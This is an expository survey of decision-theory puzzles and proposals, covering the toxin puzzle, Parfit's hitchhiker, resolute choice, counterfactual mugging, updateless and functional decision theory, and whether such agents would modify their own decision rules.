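Without the intention, her best option is to lie and hope that the scanner misses the lie, which is worth 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000. If the scanner is equally accurate for truths and lies, intending is better whenever that accuracy is above 55%. These calculations subtract the cost of the illness for everyone who intends to drink, so they value intending and drinking together. Wapner concludes that his model identifies the best option but that a rational person can't take it. He knows of no experiment that has tested whether people believe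 they would have to drink.

### The hitchhiker and the harvest

Another person can take the place of the scanner. Derek Parfit described a man stranded in the desert who will die unless a passing driver takes him to town. In a common version, the man has no money with him but could pay the driver $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The driver is an excellent judge of people and will help only if she expects him to pay. Nobody can make him pay once they arrive, and he cares only about his life and his money.

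Once he is in town, he already has what he wanted, and paying would just cost him $1,000. The driver can tell whether he would reason that way, and if he would, she leaves him in the desert. As in the toxin puzzle, somebody reads the agent's mind, and the agent gets the benefit or doesn't before choosing whether to drink the toxin or pay the driver. EDT again agrees with CDT at the last step, because at the cash machine he already knows that the driver rescued him. Unlike the billionaire, the driver wants the later act, since she wants to be paid. This gives her a motive to examine him, but it doesn't change his reasons once they reach the town.

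Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a more everyday example from Hume. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the first farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the help. If the first farmer knows that he will have sufficient reason not to return it, he can't sincerely promise to do so, and both harvest alone.

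### Resolute choice

Gauthier thinks the farmer is wrong about his reasons. He proposes that the farmer should judge whole courses of action, rather than judging each act by how well his life will go from then on, as on the usual view. The best course would be to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but the farmer can't choose that course because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. He has a reason to return the help because doing so is part of that course. By the same argument, the woman has a reason to drink the toxin and the hitchhiker has a reason to pay.

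Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* has similar results. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if a later step no longer looks best. She intends to drink the toxin, collects $1 million, then drinks it and is ill for a day. The usual alternative is *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent predicts what she will want to do at each later step and adopts the best plan she expects to carry out. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't drink, so she collects nothing.

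The obvious objection is that resolute choice asks people to do what is worse for them at the time. Gauthier's imagined objector grants that the farmer has some reason to keep his word but says he has a better reason to break it, since breaking it will make the rest of his life go better. Gauthier answers that if this were the better reason, a rational farmer would know it in advance and could never have given the assurance. The objector may then suggest that the farmer make himself believe, falsely, that he ought to return the help. Gauthier finds it troubling if someone who successfully follows his reasons does worse by his own aims than he could have done.

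The standard behind this reply, which MacIntosh (2022) states, is that the correct theory of practical rationality is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. Sjölander used a similar measure to compare populations that follow CDT and EDT. Such a standard supports adopting a resolute outlook before the scan, but a critic can accept that and still deny that drinking is rational afterwards. Levy takes this position in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, arguing that the rationality of the intention doesn't transfer to the act. He also rejects the suggestion that intending to drink amounts to a promise to oneself. Mele (1996) also criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's responses in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*.

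The objection has more force when the later act is disastrous. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two men on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other can protect himself only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Ignoring threats was the best disposition to acquire, but if the second man acts on it now, he will die over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational.

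In his revised theory of 1994, Gauthier holds that carrying out an intention is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if he had never formed the intention. The victim should then hand over the coconut. The woman should still drink the toxin, since $1 million and a day's illness are better than no offer at all, and the hitchhiker should still pay. This condition removes the worst consequences of the earlier theory but gives up some of its protection against threats. If a victim would give in once a threat became deadly, he can't convince someone who reads him perfectly that he would ignore it. Gauthier concedes that, because people deliberate at different times, no account of reasons can guarantee that following their reasons will always serve their aims best.

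### Holton's resolutions

Richard Holton's account of resolutions suggests that people can also keep to a plan by not reopening the question. He thinks temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. A man who has resolved to stop drinking may come to think, in the bar, that one drink would be best. If he sticks to his resolution, he seems to act against his own judgement. In "Rational Resolve", which Holton summarises in his *Bibliography*, he answers that it can be rational not to reconsider either what one is going to do or what it would be best to do. The man would change his mind if he thought about it again, but he doesn't. Holton therefore takes weakness of will to be revising one's intentions too readily.

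A resolution in this sense consists of two intentions, one to do the act and another not to let contrary inclinations deflect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. If the man in the bar can come to believe that having one drink is best, he can also come to believe that this is a good time to reconsider.

The toxin puzzle is a harder case for resolutions than the bar. The drinker has reason to distrust what he will think in the bar, because he expects temptation to distort it. The woman expects no distortion, and she can already see tonight that she will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow. If she refused to reconsider, she would be shutting out a conclusion she already knows is correct. Her refusal could still win her the money if she could count on it. At midnight she would have to believe that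 she will drink the toxin without reconsidering, while knowing that she would decide against it if she did reconsider.

### Spohn's reflexive decision theory

Wolfgang Spohn builds a decision of this kind into CDT. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box and drink the toxin. He thinks their models omit the cause of the act.

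He starts with a *decision graph*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends causally on the first. The usual graph for Newcomb's problem has two arrows:

boxes taken → money ← prediction

For the toxin, there are two separate chains:

drinking → how she feels

scanner reading → reward

No arrow leads into an act in such a graph, because the agent is still deciding about it and sets it herself. This is how Spohn expresses the main idea of CDT: anything that the act doesn't cause is also probabilistically independent of it. To value an act, the agent multiplies the probabilities of the other variables, each conditional on its direct causes. In Newcomb's problem this gives

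P(prediction) × P(money | boxes taken, prediction)

The first factor is the same whatever she takes, so taking both boxes is $1,000 better.

A *reflexive* decision graph adds the agent's decision, by which Spohn means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If she has decided early enough, the decision causes both the act and the thing that determines her payoff. Newcomb's problem then has two chains that start at the same point:

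decision → boxes taken → money

decision → prediction → money

The toxin graph has the same form:

decision → drinking → how she feels

decision → scanner reading → reward

All of these arrows run forward in time. An agent who looks at the second graph before midnight should decide to drink, since the reward ($10,000 in Spohn's version) far outweighs a few hours of sickness. When the time comes, she drinks without further thought.

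Ellery Eells had already added the agent's decision to the graph for Newcomb's problem, but reached the opposite conclusion. In his graph, some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision. He recommends taking both boxes, using a version of the tickle defence that relies on the agent knowing her own decision situation. Spohn instead makes the "shamefully simple" suggestion that the decision is itself the common cause.

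He then has to recover a graph of the ordinary kind, since this is what the agent uses to choose an act. He does it in two steps. *Reduction* deletes the decision from the graph. Its two effects remain correlated, so an arrow has to connect them. *Truncation* then deletes every arrow that leads into an act. Normally, reduction would draw the new arrow forward in time, from the prediction to the boxes taken. Truncation would remove it, and the agent would be back with the usual graph and the usual advice. Spohn therefore stipulates that the arrow must run from the act to the decision's other effects, even if they happened earlier:

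boxes taken → prediction → money

boxes taken → money

He doesn't think that taking a box changes the past. The backward arrow is a "shadow" of the common cause that he has deleted. He defends the stipulation by pointing out that a side effect of the decision that came after the act would keep its arrow under the normal rule, and he sees no reason why the timing of a side effect should matter to the causal structure. The agent now values her acts with

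P(prediction | boxes taken) × P(money | boxes taken, prediction)

If the predictor reads decisions with 99% accuracy and the agent always does what she has decided, both acts get the same values as under EDT. Spohn still considers himself a causal theorist, because he allows a correlation to matter only when the agent's own decision is its source. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, he says people with the desire should smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking, he says a rational person shouldn't have the desire and so shouldn't smoke.

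A conventional causal theorist will object to the backward arrow. We can see why by allowing the decision and the act to come apart:

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Decided on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Deciding to take one box is better because it causes the favourable prediction. But whichever decision she has made, taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more. Spohn's reduced graph compares only the top-left and bottom-right figures. Likewise, in the smoking example, someone who already has the dangerous desire gains nothing by not smoking.

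Spohn answers that $991,000 isn't available to her. He takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider. A woman may sincerely promise to marry a man and change her mind two weeks later, but she can't have decided to marry him while planning to decide again. From the agent's own point of view, each act therefore has exactly one decision behind it. This is a plausible account of what it takes to have decided, and it explains why nobody can aim for the top-right figure. But it doesn't show that a woman who finds herself reconsidering tomorrow afternoon ought to drink, or that she can regard the matter as closed tonight, which Kavka thought she couldn't do.

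The argument works better for the toxin than for Newcomb's problem. The billionaire makes his offer before midnight, so the woman has time to decide before the scan. In Newcomb's problem, the agent usually hears about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. In Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can still abandon her earlier view after the boxes are full, such a commitment would not settle what she does.

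### Keeping faith with an earlier self

A more recent proposal avoids claiming that the later act is rational. Most people on both sides accept that an agent would often be wise to bind herself in advance, if she could, to pay the driver or to refuse a blackmailer who only threatens people he expects to pay. She could then make a single general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, and a separate theory of commitment would study how people should bind their future selves to act irrationally. The hitchhiker at the cash machine can agree that paying gets him nothing and still pay out of loyalty to his earlier self in the desert. The proposal is meant to give the same practical advice as updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses whole policies in advance, but without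 UDT's claim that following the advice is rational at the moment of acting.

Whether people can bind themselves in this way is an empirical question. Telling yourself in the evening to get up early sometimes gets you out of bed, though the stakes are much lower. Kavka had already made an exception for "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, and he allowed that such a promise could help them win the million. But someone who cares that much about keeping promises to herself has a reason to drink the toxin the next day, so she isn't a counterexample to his view that intentions depend on reasons for action. She would also fail Mele's stricter version of the puzzle, in which the billionaire pays only people who are convinced at midnight that they will have no reason to drink.

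The general commitment also lacks Gauthier's condition that carrying out a plan must leave the agent better off than never having made it. If the best commitment for Parfit's islander was to ignore every threat, he has to keep the coconut and let the bomb go off.

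## Counterfactual mugging: a payoff settled by a policy

In the toxin puzzle, a woman's intention settles her reward, and she can check her bank account before deciding whether to drink. Transparent Newcomb, a variant of Newcomb's problem, adds another kind of dependence, because what the agent sees depends on what she would do on seeing it. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if he expected that she would take just that box on seeing the money there. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this problem to distinguish between several decision theories.

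Suppose the agent sees the million. Under CDT she should take both boxes, as she should when the second box is opaque, because she will then have $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Under EDT she should now take both too. EDT favoured one box in the original problem only because the choice was evidence about the hidden contents, and now she can see them. Since followers of either theory would take both boxes if they saw the million, a good predictor will seldom put it in the box for them.

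A policy for this problem has two parts, one for each thing the agent might see. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she would do on seeing a full box, the four possible policies have these expected winnings:

| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both boxes | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
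| Take both boxes | Take both boxes | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take one box | $10,010 |

Almost all of the money depends on how she would respond to a full box. CDT and EDT compare her acts after she has looked, when the contents are the same whichever act she chooses, so their calculations leave out this difference of about $979,000.

### Nesov's coin

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described the counterfactual mugging, a case in which the agent who follows the best policy may get nothing. In transparent Newcomb, by contrast, someone who leaves the $1,000 behind still gets a million. Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, gives the mugging these stakes. Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega predicts whether she would have paid on tails, and gives her $10,000 if so. The player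 knows all this. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that she knows the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. Her aims haven't changed and Omega hasn't deceived her. She has only stopped counting the branch in which the policy of paying would have made her money.

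CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. The correlation between an EDT agent's act and Omega's prediction gives her no reason to pay, since the prediction matters only on heads and she knows the coin didn't land heads. Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability r. On heads, a payer receives the $10,000 with probability r, and a refuser receives it by mistake with probability 1 − r. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying gains an expected 0.5 × $10,000 × (2r − 1) and costs an expected 0.5 × $100, so it is better whenever r is above 0.505.

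### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) a few months after Nesov's post. A follower of UDT asks which response to her present observation she would have wanted to commit herself to, had she considered in advance that she might end up making it. She learns what has happened, but she goes on weighing her options by her original probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give formulas for two versions. In slightly simplified notation, the first, UDT 1.0, is

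R(o) = the act a that maximises E(u | R(o) = a)

R is the agent's policy, and R(o) is the act that the policy assigns to the observation o. E(u | …) is the expected utility, calculated from the agent's original probabilities, assuming what follows the bar. When o is Omega's request for $100, the formula gives $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the player pays. EDT would also condition on o, which removes the heads branch and leaves −$100 for paying.

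UDT 1.0 chooses the response to one observation at a time, and Dai noticed in 2010 that this can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski and his co-authors give an example. An experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of having done so, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise, so it should press green twice. But if it originally assigns probability q to pressing green in the other round, green is worth $10q and red $5(1 − q), and UDT 1.0 presses red whenever q is below one third. An agent that starts out expecting itself to press red will therefore press red in both rounds. Its belief is a fixed point, because acting on it makes it correct, but the agent receives $5 instead of $10.

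Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

R = the policy r that maximises E(u | R = r)

The four policies here are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent picks the first. The two versions differ only because the agent can tell the rounds apart. If the rounds looked the same, a single act would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would press green too. The drawback of the correction is the number of policies the agent must compare. With two acts and 100 possible observations, there are about 10³⁰, and Demski and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent that chooses every response in one calculation.

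Neither version ignores evidence in ordinary decisions. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the player watches some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what she would do after the practice tosses she actually saw, her best policy is to pay unless she estimates the probability of tails to be above 100/101. A hundred practice tosses that all land tails would be just enough to make her refuse. If Omega instead rewards her in proportion to how often she would pay across all the practice tosses she might have seen, her best policy is to pay whatever she sees. Demski and his co-authors conclude that a UDT agent acts on a piece of information exactly when Omega's reasoning uses it. More generally, a UDT agent chooses as an updating agent would, unless her response in one branch affects what happens in another or how likely the branches are.

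### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, gives the same advice as UDT in these problems but uses a different calculation. MacDermott and his co-authors define it as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, and it counts logical consequences of the rule as effects, as well as physical ones. With D for the act, R for the rule and O for what the agent has observed, the theories maximise these quantities:

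CDT: E(u | do(D = d), O = o)

EDT: E(u | D = d, O = o)

FDT: E(u | do(R = r))

UDT 1.1: E(u | R = r)

The "do" means that the agent imagines setting the variable from outside, which cuts the variable off from its causes but leaves its effects in place.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that logical consequences play no part in transparent Newcomb. An FDT agent takes one box there because FDT's formula doesn't contain O, and a CDT agent that ranked policies without updating would also take one box. Logical consequences matter when two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma, the case that Soares and Fallenstein used against CDT. An FDT agent cooperates in that case because it considers what would follow if the programs' shared source code computed something different, which would change both acts.

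FDT and UDT can disagree when something other than prediction or logic connects the policy with the payoff. For example, a gene might cause both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. A policy of smoking is then evidence of the gene, so if UDT conditions on the policy, this evidence counts against smoking. FDT instead intervenes on the policy with a "do" operator, which removes the connection to the gene, so it permits smoking. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that theories of this type are often meant to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem without following EDT in medical cases.

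Applying FDT, however, requires deciding which mathematical facts would have been different if a given program had produced a different output. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists the problem of defining such conditionals among those he considers mostly wide open.

### Could CDT pay after all?

A causal theorist might reach the same policies by questioning where the agent is. Perhaps a predictor finds out what people will do by simulating them, in which case someone facing Newcomb's boxes can't rule out being the simulation. If she thinks this 50% likely, CDT values taking one box above taking both by

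0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

since in the simulation her act really does cause the predictor to fill the box. The same reasoning works for the mugging if Omega simulates the request only when the coin lands heads. A player who hears the request is then either real, on tails, or simulated, on heads. If she gives each a probability of one half and cares about the real player's money, paying is worth $4,950 to her under CDT.

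Cooper and her co-authors ask how far this idea extends. They describe each predictor, twin or other dependent party by a *dependence function*, which maps the agent's probabilities of performing each act to the other party's. For some functions, the agent can model the other party as running simulations of her. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice under a drug that erases her memory. Dorothea can model Theodora as running three simulations of her each time, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. Dorothea might therefore be any of six simulations or the real Dorothea, so she gives a probability of 1/7 to being the real one.

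The most general result from Cooper and colleagues replaces actual simulations with a rule for assigning beliefs about one's location, and requires only that the dependence function be differentiable. The policies that are best in advance are then always among those that CDT allows, but CDT may also allow worse ones, so the agent could still settle on one of those. Cooper and colleagues also show that in some problems where the dependence function has jumps, no reasonable beliefs about one's location make CDT consistently compatible with the best policy. Throughout, "best in advance" means best by evidential standards, which can differ from causal ones. For example, if a predictor relied on the agent's DNA, a causal theorist choosing a policy at any time after her birth would still take both boxes.

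This agreement requires the agent to hold odd beliefs. She has to take seriously the possibility that she is a thought in somebody else's mind, even if the predictor only looks for patterns and never simulates anyone. Cooper and her co-authors suggest that she might identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, but a causal theorist who thinks of herself as a particular person in a particular room has little reason to accept this.

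### A certain loss

The simplest objection to paying Omega is that the player knows, when she pays, that she will lose $100 and get nothing for it. Parfit's hitchhiker also hands over money for no further benefit, but he is alive because he was going to pay. A player who has seen tails has gained nothing from her policy and never will. Under resolute choice she would pay, but under Gauthier's later theory she apparently would not, because paying leaves her worse off than if she had never formed the plan.

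Supporters of UDT reply that if CDT or EDT agents could rewrite their own decision-making before the toss, they would make themselves into agents who pay. A theory that recommends its own replacement seems defective. One can answer that a sophisticated chooser, who foresees that she will refuse and never plans to do otherwise, is consistent. But she would still welcome a way to bind herself to paying, and UDT is meant to make such commitments unnecessary.

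The argument from self-replacement doesn't always favour UDT. Dai gives an unsolved puzzle in which many UDT agents and a few CDT agents are paired at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell which type their opponent is. The UDT agents cooperate because most of their opponents reason as they do. The CDT agents defect, usually against cooperators, and do better, so they have no reason to become more like the UDT agents. A commenter replied that you always benefit when others wrongly believe that your behaviour is tied to theirs, just as you benefit from being able to cheat unnoticed.

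### Whose probabilities?

UDT's advice can only be as good as its starting probabilities, which it never updates. Demski illustrates the danger with Lizard World. Suppose an agent initially gives equal probability to living on Earth and to living among lizards who value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy elsewhere agrees with a theory that updates. The agent then finds itself on Earth, with conclusive evidence that there are no such lizards, and Omega asks it for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses, whatever it learns on Earth.

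The usual claim that UDT pays in the counterfactual mugging therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the agent's original probabilities match the puzzle's fair coin and contain no other possibility that matters more. Someone writing a puzzle can stipulate this, but a real agent has to discover what situation it is in, so it needs to begin with a broad range of possibilities, including some very strange ones.

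One reply is that probabilities are subjective, so an agent has nothing better to go by than its own. Dai remarked about a related theory that he would find an arbitrary starting point unsatisfying, and a commenter answered that different starting points suit different universes and no single one is correct. Demski objects that an agent can trust its current probabilities without trusting them over its later ones. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same about her own future beliefs.

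### Paying every week

Demski also imagines that Omega returns the next week with the same request, based on the same toss, and says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000 for each week in which she would have paid $100. By her original probabilities, paying is worth as much each week as it was the first time, so under UDT she always pays. After 100 weeks, she has given away $10,000 for the sake of a heads outcome that she has known for nearly two years didn't happen.

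Many people who would pay once begin to feel foolish at this point. A defender of UDT can say that this feeling is a mistake, since she would have wanted to sign up for all the weeks at the start. Demski thinks instead that an acceptable theory should eventually lead an agent to act on what it has learned, and he states two conditions that would ensure this. In both, P₀ is the agent's original probabilities, and P₁, P₂ and so on are its probabilities after each new piece of information.

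- *Learning-UDT*: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the ones UDT would make with Pₙ as its original probabilities.
- *Eventual Learning*: at each time t, the agent follows UDT with probabilities from some stage f(t), and f(t) rises without limit as time passes.

An agent that always used its beliefs from ten weeks ago would satisfy the second condition. It would pay Omega for the first few weeks after a toss, then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent could go on paying.

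The Eventual Learning condition changes the decision theory so that old facts eventually count, whereas Learning-UDT can be met without changing UDT, by finding prior probabilities that never give too much weight to connections between branches. Nobody knows whether such probabilities exist. Demski doesn't fully endorse Eventual Learning. He imagines a critic who objects that it tells the agent to disregard good reasons, and that an agent able to foresee this would modify itself to prevent it. In 2024 he could reply that nobody had proved that UDT agents would avoid modifying themselves either.

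### Open-minded updatelessness

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) addresses the narrower problem of an agent that thinks of a possibility it hadn't considered when it adopted its policy. The agent's original probabilities don't cover this possibility, so it can't simply rely on them.

Under this proposal, an agent whose awareness has grown replaces its original probabilities with the ones it now thinks it should have started with. From then on, it follows the policy that has the highest expected value under those probabilities, among the policies consistent with what it has already done. Learning how the coin landed in the mugging does not make the agent aware of a new possibility, so an open-minded agent still pays Omega.

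They test the rule on a game of Chicken. Alice is driving towards an opponent who has predicted how she will respond to him. He swerves if he expects her to keep going whatever he does, and otherwise he keeps going. Alice gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is never to swerve. Then her opponent unexpectedly keeps going, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy, meaning that he would keep going no matter what he predicted. If p is the probability she now thinks she should have given to this, never swerving had an expected payoff of −10p, and swerving when he keeps going had a payoff of −1. She should therefore swerve if p is above 0.1.

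An opponent who isn't crazy can exploit this. If he knows that Alice will think he might be crazy when she sees him keep going, he keeps going and she swerves. Macé and his co-authors consider a second rule that avoids this. The agent revises its policy after a growth in awareness unless that would let an adversary exploit it, in which case it keeps to a policy it accepted before. But under this rule, Alice drives on even if she now thinks the opponent is quite likely to be crazy. They prefer the first rule and accept that others may sometimes exploit the agent, because no rule can always both avoid exploitation and be best by the revised probabilities.

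LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* later uses the name more broadly, for any attempt to let an updateless agent's probabilities change somewhat without full updating.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

In November 2025 Demski published *Geometric UDT*, which replaces the fixed average over possible worlds with a bargain among them. He motivates it with a machine that will soon learn whether humans value rainbows or puppies, which are equally likely. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. UDT makes whatever people turn out to value, because that has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50.

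Now suppose people care just as much about what the machine would have done in the other world. Always making rainbows is worth 200 if they value rainbows and 0 otherwise, or 100 on average. Making what people value is still worth 95. A machine that follows UDT therefore fills the world with rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT avoids this as follows. Divide the original probabilities into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. Let r₀ be the policy of a theory that updates, which serves as the fallback if the hypotheses can't agree. Then choose the policy r that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback:

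[E(u | r, H₁) − E(u | r₀, H₁)] × [E(u | r, H₂) − E(u | r₀, H₂)] × …

This is the Nash bargaining solution from economics. A commenter noted that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule must also exclude policies that leave a hypothesis worse off. In the second puppy case, the fallback is to make what people value. Any extra rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so no bargain can improve on the fallback, and the machine keeps to it.

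Under this rule, whether the agent pays depends on how we divide up the hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis contains the fair coin, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, so the agent pays. Demski had already noted in 2024 that the tails branch gains nothing from a bargain over a single mugging, but that a larger bargain might include one. For example, a second Omega could ask for $100 on heads and offer $10,000 on tails. Paying both Omegas would then gain each branch $9,900.

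Demski identifies a more serious weakness. If two hypotheses rank bargains in exactly opposite orders, any bargain that is better under one is worse under the other, so at least one factor in the product is always zero or negative. No bargain then scores above the fallback, even one that is better under every other hypothesis and makes no difference under those two. If the range of hypotheses is broad enough, every hypothesis has an opposite of this kind.

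Another commenter doubted that the rule solves a real problem. The commenter argued that if people care equally about both worlds, there is no point in finding out which one they live in, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski replied that this is right if the 50-50 division represents what people want. If it represents their uncertainty about what they really value, he thinks they should prefer a policy that they know serves their true values better, whichever those are. But preferring such a policy means giving up maximising expected utility by one's honest probabilities, which was UDT's original justification.

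### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Omega can use a digit of π instead of a coin. It asks for $100 if some very distant binary digit is 1, and if the digit is 0 it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been 1. Before calculating the digit, an agent may reasonably give each value a probability of one half, and a policy of paying then looks as good as it does with a coin. But only one of the values is logically possible, so an agent who pays the $100 is acting for the benefit of a world in which arithmetic is different. A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the LessWrong version of Demski's 2024 post, suggested that a player whom Omega visits daily might stop paying on the day she would have worked out the digit anyway.

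Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a version for agents whose beliefs come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. An agent can take $5 or $10. It knows the value of a bit b, which a much more powerful predictor considers equally likely to be 0 or 1. If b is 1, the agent receives a large reward, say $1,000, provided that the predictor thinks the agent would have taken the $5 if b had been 0.

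The best policy is to take $5 when b is 0 and $10 when b is 1. Averaged over the two values, it pays

0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × ($10 + $1,000) = $507.50

An agent that learns from experience won't find this policy and will learn to take $10 every time. When b is 0, no reward is available, and $10 is better than $5. When b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if b were 0. Its present act doesn't affect that, so $10 is better again. Garrabrant assumes the predictor knows exactly what the agent would do with either bit, so bad predictions don't cause this problem. The problem is also separate from his first obstacle, which concerns options that the agent never takes.

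He thinks problems of this form are common. Someone who doesn't know a secret may refuse to answer questions about it, even though refusing does her some social harm, so that her refusal reveals nothing when she does know one. Poker players bluff with some weak hands for a similar reason.

UDT would solve the hidden-bit problem by going back to the agent's probabilities from before it knew b. An ideal Bayesian agent can do this because its original probabilities already contain every belief it will ever hold, as a probability conditional on what it might observe. A logical inductor's original probabilities don't contain its later beliefs in this way. Its traders gradually correct its prices as it carries out more calculations, and its guarantees concern the long run, so its earliest probabilities, which Demski and his co-authors call "terrible", can be almost anything. Because these probabilities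 are arbitrary, a policy that looks best by them is arbitrary too.

A second difficulty is the size of belief states. A computer that thinks for longer changes its beliefs without observing anything new in the world, so a policy would have to assign acts to whole states of belief. But at any moment a logical inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all of those probabilities is much longer than any of those sentences. The inductor can't weigh up its possible future states of belief because it hasn't yet assigned them probabilities. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra conditions on the probabilities of very long sentences, which would allow us to treat the inductor's changes in belief as Bayesian updates. Demski and Martín Soto have also defined a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues say it "is not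 a very good one".

### Learning against commitment

Better mathematics may not be enough, because the difficulty seems to lie in what UDT is trying to do. An agent that lets its acts depend on a fact can use that fact wherever it is relevant, but its possible selves then each act for their own branch, and other agents can exploit the dependence. If its acts don't depend on the fact, the agent keeps the benefits of coordination but can't use what it has learned. It faces this tradeoff with every fact it might learn, including facts about mathematics and about what other agents will do.

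An agent that learns everything before deciding which facts to use must either let what it has learned influence that decision or decide from its original probabilities. As defenders of UDT point out, an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it can react to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. This leaves open how the earlier self should choose the reactions. Agents with different original probabilities will choose differently, and no rule independent of those probabilities determines which facts are safe to depend on.

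In the game of Chicken, each driver wants to commit first so that the other has to give way. Thinking about the other driver gives her information that might make her swerve, so she has a motive to commit as early as possible, when she knows least. Two updateless drivers who each think the other will probably yield will both commit to driving straight and crash.

An agent could compromise by updating on calculations but not on observations. It would pay when the mugging depends on an ordinary coin but not when it depends on a digit the agent has calculated, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But it would give up the reward in Garrabrant's problem, and it might lose to rivals who commit before doing their own calculations.

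A more radical criticism is that UDT takes the demand for consistency too far. Consistency with one's earlier beliefs is worth having if those beliefs were reasonable, but an agent's first beliefs about the world are mostly errors. Evidence normally corrects them, but under UDT an agent that began with a mistake about mathematics could follow a bad strategy forever, even after finding the mistake. It is also unclear how far back the agent should go when choosing its policy, since the earliest viewpoint is from before it existed, when it knew nothing about its universe. The critic proposes instead that the agent use EDT to choose policies for the future, based on everything it knows now. Such an agent would pay Omega if it had foreseen the offer before the toss, and refuse if it first heard of the offer after the coin landed tails. But if it could make permanent commitments as soon as it was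 switched on, it would also make them in ignorance.

### Agents that leave their own rule alone

Much of the case for UDT rests on the claim that its followers would have no reason to change themselves, and *Understanding Trust* contains the first attempts to prove it. One stage of an agent trusts a later stage if it wouldn't modify that stage given the chance. A property of an agent "tiles" if each stage trusts the next to keep it. Following CDT doesn't tile in Newcomb's problem, because before the predictor examines it, a CDT agent would prefer to turn itself into a one-boxer.

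The result for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces. This excludes worlds where agents are punished for how they think. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, perhaps by having the agent pretend to modify itself. The two policies are then worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is short because UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses together, so the agent has no later decision to trust or distrust.

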